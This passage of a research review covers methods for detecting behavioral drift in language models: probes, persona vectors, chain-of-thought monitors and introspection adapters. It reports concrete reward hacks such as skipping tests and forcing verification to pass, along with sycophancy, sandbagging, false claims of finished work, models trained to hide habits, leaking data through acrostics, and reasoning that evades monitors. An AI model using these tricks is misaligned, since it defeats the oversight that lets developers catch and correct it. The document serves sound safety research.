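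Jiang and colleagues found a similarly small gap on a much larger scale. A classifier using 22 simple features of the final code and tests scored 0.985, and the probe scored 0.987. Combining the two kinds of evidence gave 0.997. But the simple checks depended on someone choosing the right features. Fifteen features of the code's structure scored 0.988 when the model could edit the tests. When the model couldn't edit them and cheated in other ways, such as hard-coding the expected answers, the same features scored 0.500, no better than guessing. Adding features that looked for the example inputs and outputs in the code raised this to 0.973, while the probe scored 0.997.

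Sycophancy is a better case for probes because a single response may not reveal it. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes about 200 prompts on which Qwen3-32B reliably switched its answer when the user stated a preference. In its reasoning, the model defended the new answer without mentioning the user. A probe on its activations distinguished these responses from ones written without the stated preference, with an AUROC of 0.77. This is probably an overestimate, because the researchers tested the probe on its own training data. Rerunning each prompt without the preference would also expose the switch, but it would require generating a second response.

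There is less evidence that probes can detect hacks when the hack isn't visible in the output than when it is. Wilhelm and colleagues conclude that activations can reveal hacking behind outputs that look harmless, but they relied on GPT-4o to label those outputs as hacks or not. If their monitor had flagged a hack that GPT-4o couldn't see, it would have counted as a false alarm.

### Old probes on new checkpoints

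A probe's weights stay fixed while the model changes, so the probe may not track those changes as Guo and colleagues' trained explanations did. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), linear probes for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B often became less accurate after fine-tuning. With LoRA, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of tests. Storing the model's weights at lower precision rarely affected the probes' accuracy.

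The damage depended heavily on what the probe detected. Across all the updates, drops of this size occurred in 57% of tests for probes that detected personal information, but in only 8% for probes concerned with refusal. The lower figure does not show that the models kept refusing, because those probes classified the prompt, distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. A model can still recognize an unsafe request after it has stopped refusing it, as *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* reports. To track refusals, a developer needs a probe whose labels record whether the model refused.

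Stale probes may be easy to repair. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, without new labels, fixed all 111 failures Duan tried it on. Retraining the probes also recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the information rather than erased it. Duan did not test reinforcement learning, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor needed no repair in that setting.

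### Following sycophancy with a persona vector

Drift in a model's attitude is a matter of degree, and a *persona vector* is meant to measure it. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, build on a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. They prompt a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and prompt it again to show the opposite. A second model keeps only the responses that follow the instruction and make sense. Subtracting the average activations gives the vector:

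v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

To track sycophancy, a developer could have every checkpoint answer the same ordinary prompts, then compute (h̄ · v) / ‖v‖, where h̄ is the average activation over the answers and ‖v‖ is the length of v. A rising value would mean the model's activations during ordinary answers were becoming more like its activations when it is told to be sycophantic. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors predict the personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) proposes using similar measurements to study how training data shapes a model's default persona.

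For this to work, the vector must keep representing the same trait as the model changes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published checkpoints. Adding these early vectors to the activations of the finished model, which had since gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, still shifted its answers toward the trait.

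But a direction that can cause a trait may still detect it poorly. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a sycophancy direction barely separated advice that centrally challenged the user from advice that didn't challenge them at all (AUROC 0.57).

A single direction may also be too simple, because sycophancy includes several behaviors that can change separately. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three sycophancy tests on the published checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. During the final stage of training, reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, the share of answers agreeing with the user's opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. The rate at which the model abandoned correct answers under pressure rose only from 63.8% to 67.9%, and a measure of flattery and excessive tact fell slightly, from 87.9% to 86.8%. A monitor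 that combined these measures into one number would have missed most of these differences.

Yang and colleagues also extracted a sycophancy direction from the finished model, using pairs of multiple-choice answers that agreed or disagreed with a user's opinion. Adding it to OLMo's activations raised sycophancy in free-form answers by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, while subtracting it lowered sycophancy by 11 points. They used the direction to score training data and left monitoring during training to future work. The rise in OLMo's agreement is therefore documented drift during reinforcement learning that no persona vector has yet detected.

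### A probe finds what it was trained to find

The main weakness of probes is that they detect whatever separated the bad examples from the good ones in their training data. When Jiang and colleagues labeled every attempted shortcut as bad, two of their probes detected attempts with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.98 on problems where the model could edit the tests. When they labeled only successful shortcuts as bad, the same two designs scored 0.30 and 0.65. The probe that scored 0.30 did worse than guessing because its training data labeled failed attempts to cheat as good behavior.

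Probes can also do worse on hacks missing from their training data. Those trained without examples of test tampering scored only 0.76 to 0.82 at detecting it, but they still scored 0.99 on unfamiliar shortcuts within the solution code. In a different coding environment, one probe scored 0.92 and another 0.63, although the second had scored higher in the original environment.

A developer would have had no reason to build a goblin probe before the goblins appeared. Trained self-explanations have the same limit when the question has to name the cue, because the developer must already know which cue to ask about.

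*Activation oracles* are an attempt to remove this limit. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In one demonstration, they fine-tuned a model to play a game in which it hinted at a secret word without saying it, and the oracle revealed both the word and the purpose of the game. A developer could in principle ask an oracle an open question, such as whether the model is behaving strangely, without choosing a category first.

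*Current activation oracles are hard to use* gives this hope some support. The researchers added a weak "pirate" direction to Qwen's activations. The resulting text still looked normal, and a language model that read it detected nothing unusual, but the oracle's output mentioned the sea and a desire for adventure.

On more realistic tasks, the same oracles often confabulated. When asked what a model was thinking about during a problem on arranging plates, one oracle answered that the model was considering the letters in the word "BANANA." It kept answering 10 or 12 when asked which number a model was about to give for various sums, even when the correct answer was −8369. In another test, about half of the answers were too vague to be useful. On the sycophancy prompts, the oracle did little better than chance.

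Correct answers can be misleading too. Much of an oracle's training consists of recovering the words around an activation, so it may only be paraphrasing nearby text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* adds that an oracle is also a capable language model and can sometimes answer from its own knowledge. To check for paraphrasing, the researchers gave a model either a complete puzzle or one with a key fact missing, then probed the same words in both. In 53 of 54 pairs, the oracle gave both versions the same verdict on whether information was missing, and it never correctly named the missing fact.

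## The case for reading the chain of thought

Reasoning models often write down a plan in ordinary language before carrying it out, so a developer can tell a chain-of-thought monitor to look for any attempt to get around the task, including methods nobody foresaw. Probes and trained self-explanations are more restricted, because a probe needs examples of what it should detect and a self-explanation covers only the question someone asks.

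Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons to expect a model's plans to appear in its chain of thought. Models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and they tend to do so on easier ones too. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute.

### Why plans end up in the text

Language models need to write out long calculations because nearly all the leading ones are transformers. To produce each token, a transformer passes activations upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result from an upper layer can reach a lower one only through the token that the model writes and then reads as new input. If a model has 60 layers and a problem takes 600 steps that must be done in order, one per layer, the calculation has to pass through written text at least nine times.

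This guarantees that some of the reasoning is in the text, but not that anyone can read it. Korbak and colleagues expect it to be readable by default because models learn from human writing and mostly keep using words in their ordinary senses. They also concede that a model could write down harmless steps while the incriminating ones happen in its activations.

Reinforcement learning may help too. When the reward depends only on the final result, nothing directly penalizes the reasoning for looking bad, so it can contain intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that stating a plan can also make it more likely to succeed. Once a model has written that a task looks hard and that it will try skipping some tests, code that skips the tests is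 a more natural continuation than a real solution. If the hack earns a high reward, training reinforces the statement along with the code.

### How the monitor works

The monitor is usually an ordinary language model with written instructions. Developers can show it the reasoning alone, the actions and final answer alone, or everything. Baker and colleagues told GPT-4o to look for signs that a coding model was hacking or skipping the tests instead of implementing what the task required. They used the rollouts GPT-4o flagged as suspicious to find and fix faults in the training environments.

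A monitor can be much less capable than the model it watches because recognizing a stated plan is easier than working out what code is for. In one rollout from OpenAI's training run, the model wrote in its chain of thought that the tests checked only a certain function and that a genuine solution would be hard. It then considered a "fudge" that made the verification function always return true. A monitor that saw only the code would have to understand the repository and its tests to catch this, while one that could read the reasoning would only have to understand a few sentences. Even GPT-4o-mini, which is even weaker at programming, caught some of the hacks.

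### Watching a frontier model during training

Baker and colleagues reported in March 2025 that they had run their monitor live while OpenAI trained what was then its most advanced model. Two hacks spread to nearly every training environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that caused the tests to be skipped. The researchers later found both by searching for the telltale code, and they used the matches to score two versions of the monitor:

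| What GPT-4o could read | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Share of alarms that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Reading the reasoning cut the share of missed hacks from 40% to 5%. It added few false alarms, and the last column probably overstates how many, because an alarm for any other kind of misbehavior counted as false.

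The 95% figure applies only to two hacks that a simple text search could find once people knew about them. It can't be a general detection rate, because nobody knows how many hacks both the monitor and the researchers missed. The monitor detected the skipped tests before the researchers did, which is better evidence for early warning, though both found the early exit at about the same time. The monitor also caught hacks confined to particular problems, such as recovering the reference solution from leftover compiled files, or writing a replacement for an entire library, such as pandas, to override the functions that checked the model's work. It caught all of these using the same general instructions, which contained no examples of the hacks.

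In a second experiment with a smaller model, GPT-4o read only the reasoning. Its recall in detecting cheating approached 100% as training went on, although nobody updated the monitor. Recall rose because the smaller model's reasoning became more explicit about the intention to cheat.

### An opportunity that could disappear

Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile because it depends on how developers currently train models. More reinforcement learning on outcomes could make the text less readable, since a reward for correct answers does not favor readable English. Developers may also score the reasoning itself, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, which can teach models to conceal their intentions. Even a reward on the final answer can affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. A new architecture could also let a model reason at length in its activations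 instead of in text.

The researchers therefore want developers to test regularly how well monitors can read their models' reasoning, publish the results and act on them. If monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint. The researchers also warn against treating harmless-looking reasoning as strong evidence of safety on tasks that a model could complete without writing out its reasoning.

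OpenAI has already applied some of this pressure by accident. After discovering that it had graded reasoning during training, it concluded that the grading was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found that OpenAI's evidence removed most, but not all, of the concern.

### A score for monitorability

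To track such changes, a developer needs a score that stays comparable while the model changes. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a chosen property of a model's actions. It depends on the monitor as well as the model, since honest reasoning in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. They built three types of test:

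- **Intervention tests** change the prompt and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. One, like Guo and colleagues' moral-judgment task, varies whether a story is the user's own.
- **Process tests** use problems with few valid solutions. If a model correctly calculates the speed of a short-lived particle, for example, it must have used one of a few results from relativity, and the monitor has to find it in the text.
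- **Outcome-property tests** use tasks where the researchers can establish independently what the model did. If the model passes the tests on an impossible programming task, it must have cheated.

Their metric is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The score is the true positive rate (recall) multiplied by the true negative rate (1 minus the false positive rate). A monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Random guessing at even odds scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. Unlike F1, the score doesn't rise just because hacks become more common, so it is better for comparing checkpoints.

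Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell whether a hint caused any particular answer. Suppose a model picks option D 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with the hint "D." The hint accounts for at least 60 of those 85 points, or 71% of the D answers. If the monitor attributes 60% of the D answers to the hint, its true positive rate, which is capped at 1, is 0.60 / 0.71, or about 0.85. Suppose the monitor also correctly raises no alarm on 98% of the runs without the hint and on 90% of the hinted runs that ended in another answer. The true negative rate is the geometric mean of those two figures. The score is the product of the true positive and true negative rates, 0.85 × √(0.98 × 0.90), or about 0.80.

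Guan and colleagues found most leading models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only the actions, and those that saw everything usually did best. A developer could often improve monitorability with little loss of capability by using a smaller model and letting it reason longer, although this took more computing power overall.

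The clearest failures came from tasks where the model's tools were broken and it only had to claim it had finished. Such a false claim takes little planning, so the chain of thought may contain nothing incriminating.

Guan and colleagues also tested checkpoints from two large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Average monitorability rose early in both and then stayed fairly steady, apart from a considerable drop midway through the Codex run. Most of these changes matched changes in the length of the reasoning. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability at that scale, but stressed that they had studied only two runs.

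A measurement error made the model seem harder to monitor late in training on a test for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), the same researchers explain that the model had nearly stopped sandbagging, so the score came mostly from ordinary mistakes that looked like sandbagging by chance. They now use some of the samples to choose questions where the intervention has a clear effect and the rest to calculate the score. In other comparisons of checkpoints, too, a monitor may seem to get worse because the behavior it detects is disappearing.

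Reading the chain of thought and questioning the model can also work together. When Guan and colleagues asked models follow-up questions and gave the monitor the new reasoning, monitorability rose substantially in many of the tests. Unlike Guo and colleagues, they did not train the models to explain themselves, and they describe the finding as preliminary.

### The decline in 2026

As late as March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. In September, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial decrease in monitorability. On an updated version of Guan and colleagues' tests, monitors that read Astra's reasoning scored lower than they did with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. Monitors that read everything also did worse.

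The size of the fall depends on how much the model writes. OpenAI found an especially large gap at medium reasoning effort, where Astra wrote much less than Sol and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. The gap narrowed when both models wrote longer reasoning of similar length. On impossible coding tasks it largely closed, but Astra remained harder to monitor when the reasoning was short, partly because it tended to describe a hack as ordinary code restructuring.

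Monitors that read only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but not always because Astra behaved better. In one simulated leak of confidential figures, Astra usually hid the data in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods, such as acrostics.

Astra relies on written reasoning less than earlier models did. According to the system card, the set of tasks it can complete without written reasoning is "greatly expanded." UK AISI's tests suggest that these tasks may now be about ten times as long, measured by how long they take people. This weakens the argument from necessity for the tasks Astra can now do without writing out its reasoning.

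Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about the style or content of their reasoning, such as alternating uppercase and lowercase letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the history question it had been given. Its reasoning described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, and it still answered correctly. The compliance rates measure controllability, which is a warning sign for monitorability but not a direct measure of it.

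Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models, and the cause is still uncertain. The company is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and quite confident that architecture changes do not explain the rise. It has found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs for a task inside unrelated text, so the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to misbehavior that takes little reasoning.

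Because of the decline, fewer flags from a chain-of-thought monitor are no longer enough to show that a model misbehaves less. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 real coding tasks and judged misbehavior from their reasoning. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. If false alarms were negligible, a drop in the monitor's recall from 90% to 42% would produce the same result with no improvement in behavior. Some of the improvement is probably real, because Astra also did better on tests that count actions. On very hard hacking challenges with a tempting but forbidden target nearby, Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did.

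Other developers and testers report similar trends. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind as finding Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, although its reasoning remains legible and informative. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from pre-release testing that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

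Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect the trend to continue as OpenAI's models become more intelligent. They found that models that predict text better after pretraining also perform better without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can make reasoning more controllable. They call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link between better text prediction and silent reasoning. If that link holds, monitorability could fall even if a developer never puts pressure on the reasoning.

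### Reasoning that omits the cause

An older objection is that readable reasoning can still leave out what determined the answer. One of OpenAI's tests asks for a diagnosis and sometimes includes the patient's own opinion. Over many samples, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave a medical justification that looked independent of it. Astra remained less monitorable than Sol on this test even when both wrote at length. Qwen3-32B's sycophantic answers followed the same pattern.

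Supporters of monitoring reply that reasoning can be incomplete as long as it is informative. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Any monitor that knows this fact can still follow the calculation. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) likewise requires only that the text reveal the key factors behind an answer.

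This reply answers the general complaint that reasoning is incomplete, but it doesn't cover diagnosis, where the monitor is looking for the missing factor. The same paper, as its title indicates, also demonstrates failures on tasks that the model can't solve without writing out its reasoning. A model may need the text for its calculations and still leave out why it favored one answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes this missing information from illegible text and from mistakes by the monitor. A better monitor might avoid those mistakes, but it can't recover information that the text doesn't contain. The paper reports that training for monitorability can help, but leaves open whether the gains survive further training.

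Reading the chain of thought is most useful for detecting behavioral drift when the new habit involves a plan, as tampering with tests often does. A model can mention goblins or judge a user's story a little too kindly without a plan, so all of its reasoning could look normal while such habits spread.

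## Can a changed model say what changed when nobody tells it where to look?

Developers don't plan behavioral drift, so they can't list in advance every question worth asking about it. Guo and colleagues' trained explanations cover only the cues named in the question. To detect a habit like the goblin mentions through a self-report, a developer would have to ask an open question, such as whether the model has any unusual tendencies, and get a specific and true answer.

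### What models report without special training

Models already have some of this ability. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Both kinds of data can make a model harmful well beyond trivia or code, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the damage. At each stage, they asked the models to rate themselves on six scales, such as good to evil and honest to dishonest. Across 15 models, the self-ratings and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

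After the repair, however, the models rated themselves too favorably. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, while their self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14. A developer relying on the self-ratings would have thought the models were nearly back to normal. The questions also named the traits, which made them much easier to answer than open questions. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked fine-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes general questions, and fewer than 10% of the answers named the behavior that the fine-tuning had taught.

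### One adapter for hundreds of altered copies

An *introspection adapter* is a small set of added weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early version. The researchers trained thousands of copies of a model, each to keep bringing up one topic, such as basketball, when the prompt began with a secret code. They trained an adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others by asking "What topic were you trained on?" without the code. In one comparison, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. But the question already specifies that the model learned a topic. An adapter trained to name topics was essentially useless for summarizing news that a model had learned, and vice versa.

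Shenoy and colleagues wanted an adapter that could answer more general questions. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct an instruction, for example to downplay safety problems as a dishonest car mechanic would. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model on the responses with the instruction removed, so the copy learned to behave that way unprompted. They did this for hundreds of behaviors, including harmless quirks, harmful roles, rules of thumb, and habits that appear only after a trigger. Each copy's label is a first-person description of its behavior, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead."

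They then froze all the copies and trained a single adapter to work with every one of them, minimizing

loss = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)].

M is the original model, Δᵢ is the change in weights that produced copy i, and A is the adapter, the only part that training updates. The question x is general, such as whether the model has odd traits that appear only with some kinds of prompt, and y is the correct description. E averages over copies and questions.

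Every copy uses the same adapter, so the adapter can't memorize one answer to each question. A copy that adds spelling errors and a copy that keeps mentioning tidal pools may get the same question, but their correct answers differ, and only Δᵢ distinguishes the two copies. The loss would be about 4.6 if the adapter gave each of 100 possible descriptions a probability of 0.01, and about 0.1 if it used Δᵢ to give the right one a probability of 0.9.

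Training on correct descriptions still left the adapter prone to inventing behaviors. Shenoy and colleagues therefore set aside a tenth of the behaviors for a second stage. They had the adapter write reports on those copies, and another model scored each report from 1 to 10 for how well it matched the true description. They paired reports scoring at least 7 with reports scoring at least 2 points lower, and paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviors. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss for each pair is

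loss = −log σ(β(g⁺ − g⁻)).

Here g⁺ is how much the log probability of the better report has risen since this stage began, g⁻ is the same quantity for the worse report, and β is a constant. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the adapter shifts toward the better report. This stage made reports more accurate for both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of behavior. Shenoy and colleagues think it worked by suppressing made-up claims, though many remained.

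The adapter may be bringing out information that is already in the model. In Qwen3-14B, a minimal adapter on a single layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. Words related to a copy's quirk were also detectable in its middle layers without the adapter, but the signal faded before the final layers.

### Tests on models that hide a habit

Shenoy and colleagues tested whether the adapter worked on models unlike its training copies, using a benchmark that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues introduced in *AuditBench* (2026). It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviors and further trained not to reveal it. Some behaviors resemble what reinforcement learning can produce, such as deferring to users who are wrong or hard-coding the expected results of impossible programming tests. An AI investigator chats with a model, uses whatever extra tool the researchers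 provide, and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behavior is right.

The investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with the introspection adapter. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads the model's internals. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for a tool that has another model write many text fragments for the target to continue, which would reduce the adapter's lead to about one point. Both tools did considerably better than chat alone, which succeeded in 35.5% of runs. *LoRAcles* describes a newer method that trains a language model to take the weights of a LoRA fine-tune as input and answer questions about them, and also reports state-of-the-art results on AuditBench.

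Allowing ten guesses is a lenient test for a monitor, since a developer would have to check up to nine wrong ones. The adapter's own answers would also need checking. It described the hidden behavior correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models, but it also gave false descriptions.

Success on AuditBench also depends on how a model acquired its behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing the behavior and others on example conversations. Averaged over the tools they tested, success ranged from 51.3% on a group trained on documents to 22.2% on a group trained on conversations, with stronger training against disclosure. Reinforcement learning also teaches through responses instead of descriptions, so the second group probably represents it better. Even that group may be too easy, because Sheshadri and colleagues implanted one narrow behavior in each model,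 and they warn that concerning behaviors that emerge more diffusely may be harder to find.

In one test, Shenoy and colleagues used a "reward-model sycophant", which other researchers had trained to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, the kind of grader used in reinforcement learning, and to conceal this. Over 100 general questions, the model named 2 of these behaviors without the adapter and 16 with it, including one that it had generalized to without direct training. But it never stated the goal behind them, getting high scores from the reward model. The adapter had been trained on copies with one labeled behavior each, so its training included no examples of several behaviors with a common cause. A developer could investigate the 16 reported behaviors and might still work out the cause from them.

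The adapter also gave a weak signal on two models that the UK's AI Security Institute had built to sandbag on tests. Ten other detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of these models' responses described some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The details were usually wrong, and many responses described a password that unlocked better performance, a pattern from the adapter's training set. Shenoy and colleagues caution that the two models might share some other feature with the sandbagging copies in that set, and they had no harmless Llama models as a control.

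False details like these suggest that when the question is open, what the adapter can report depends largely on its training set. With Qwen3-14B, increasing the number of training categories from one to seven raised accuracy on new behaviors of familiar kinds from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then leveled off. The mix of categories also mattered. Adding harmless roles to a Llama adapter's training set cut its accuracy on AuditBench's misaligned models from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because the added examples biased it toward describing behavior as harmless.

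The adapter can sometimes identify a new behavior but not its trigger. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally in plain English. A second model condensed the adapter's answers into lists of five guesses, and on average 57.8% of the lists included the loss of refusals. The adapter never mentioned the ciphers. One list that included the loss of refusals began with a false guess the adapter often made, that the model downplayed medical emergencies.

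### Side effects that nobody implanted

In all these tests, researchers chose a behavior and trained a model to have it. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studied changes that were often accidental. The team took 213 fine-tunes of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B-it that other people had published for purposes such as medical questions, translation and coding, and tested each for changes in how it handled harmful requests.

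The tests used 1,523 prompts in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks, fraud and copyright infringement. A judge model scored every response from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The shift in a category is the fine-tuned model's average score minus the original model's. A shift of at least 0.08 counts as "slightly riskier" and one of at least 0.60 as "substantially riskier." Decreases of the same sizes get matching "safer" labels, and anything in between counts as "largely unchanged." On average, the fine-tuned models became riskier in many categories but safer on copyright, and fine-tunes of the same model often differed widely.

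Yoshida and colleagues trained a standard adapter to report these labels, along with a new *delta-aware* version. The two differ in how they compute the output h of a layer:

standard: h = W₀x + Δh + f(x)

delta-aware: h = W₀x + g(W₀x, Δh)

W₀x is the original model's output for the input x, Δh is what the fine-tuning adds, and f and g are small transformations that the adapter learns. In the standard version, f depends only on the layer's input. In the delta-aware version, g receives the original output and the fine-tuning's addition separately, so it can respond directly to what has changed. When the researchers gave g only the sum of the two, the adapter's score for assigning the five labels in the hardest test fell from 32.5 to 17.5 on the measure described below.

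The researchers compared both adapters against a probe that read the fine-tuned model's activations at the end of the question. They also tested random guessing, always guessing the most common label in the training data, and asking the fine-tuned model without an adapter. Training covered nine categories and most of the models. They kept the remaining four categories for testing, along with 21 models whose owners had no models in the training set.

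| Average score | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-aware adapter | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |
| Standard adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| Probe | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Most common label | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Random guess | 24.8 | 26.1 | 25.6 |
| Model without an adapter | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |

Each number is the average of eight percentages: accuracy and *macro-F1*, with three labels and with five, for each of the two original models. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The models without an adapter scored worse than random partly because any answer that didn't contain exactly one of the five label phrases counted as wrong.

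The probe did best when the models were familiar and the categories were new. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the probe may have picked up regularities specific to those models. For instance, if a fine-tune became riskier in most of the nine training categories, recognizing that fine-tune would help the probe guess the direction of change in the other four. The delta-aware adapter had the highest average when the models were new, but Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the classification results alone don't establish a clear practical advantage for adapters.

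The right column is closest to unplanned drift, and the advantage over simple guessing there is small. Always guessing the most common label gave the correct direction of the shift (safer, riskier or unchanged) 48.4% of the time for Qwen and 51.0% for Gemma. The standard adapter did worse, with 47.0% and 43.6%, and so did the probe. The delta-aware adapter scored 56.3% and 51.9%, but its 0.9-point lead on Gemma is negligible because the test set had only nine Gemma models.

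A shortcut may also have raised some of the scores. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reexamined two earlier experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal states. Simple classifiers that saw only features of the input did at least as well as the models. In Yoshida and colleagues' test, the question names the category, and the typical shift differs between categories. A method could therefore learn that models usually become safer on copyright and riskier on misinformation without learning anything about the particular model. A baseline that guesses the same label for every category doesn't measure how well this shortcut would do.

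### What a written report adds

Unlike a probe, which can return only the labels it was trained on, an adapter can write a report. Yoshida and colleagues trained both adapters to write 200 to 300 words on how a model's behavior had changed in a given category. They also had GPT-5.6 Luna compare the original and fine-tuned responses and write ten reference reports. Luna then scored the adapters' reports for coverage of the main findings and for precision, meaning whether the reference reports supported their claims. Both adapters improved on the unaided model in all six combinations of original model and test setting, and the delta-aware adapter had the higher combined score each time.

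In one example about cyberattacks, according to a reference report, the fine-tuned model refused direct requests more explicitly and suggested legal alternatives more often, but it still discussed ways to hide an attack when the request included technical detail. A single label of safer, riskier or unchanged could not describe both tendencies. The delta-aware adapter's report described both and scored 5 out of 5, while the standard adapter's report mostly described stable refusals and scored 3.

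It is less clear how much of such a report is specific to the model. Many fine-tunes probably still refuse direct requests for malware, so a generic report on cyberattacks might also score reasonably well. Yoshida and colleagues compared the adapters' reports with those of the unaided models, but not with a generic report for each category. The same model also wrote the reference summaries and judged the reports, so a tendency it overlooked could be missing from both the references and the scores.

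Even the studies that used written reports don't answer this question. Shenoy and colleagues asked open questions, but mostly about behaviors that someone had implanted. Yoshida and colleagues studied unplanned changes, but they always named the category, and all 13 categories concern harmful requests. Neither study tested whether an adapter could answer an open question about an unplanned change unrelated to harmful requests, such as a change in flattery or a new favorite word.

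### Questioning one checkpoint after another

To monitor a training run, a developer could build an adapter for the starting model, attach it to a copy of each later checkpoint, and ask the same open questions every time. This would not affect the run, whereas Guo and colleagues' method mixes explanation training into it. The developer would have to make hundreds of altered copies before the run began.

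Developers would also need to question the starting checkpoint, because the adapter reports some old habits as well as new ones. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviors, including hard-coded test results. When a model acquired the behavior after the adapter was trained, 22% and 26% of answers named it. When the model used to train the adapter already had the behavior, the rates were 8% and 10%, compared with 0% without an adapter. The adapter is more sensitive to changes than to existing habits, which suits monitoring, but a single report can't show whether a habit is new.

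Comparing each checkpoint with the start would also cancel out false claims that the adapter makes up at a constant rate. If none of 100 answers mentioned hard-coded tests at the start and 22 did later, the increase would be unlikely to be due to chance. But a developer who doesn't know what to look for has to compare every theme in the answers. If 200 themes each had a 1% chance of a misleading rise, about two would cause false alarms at each checkpoint. The adapter could also start making up claims more or less often as training changes the model, for the same reason that the sandbagging result is uncertain.

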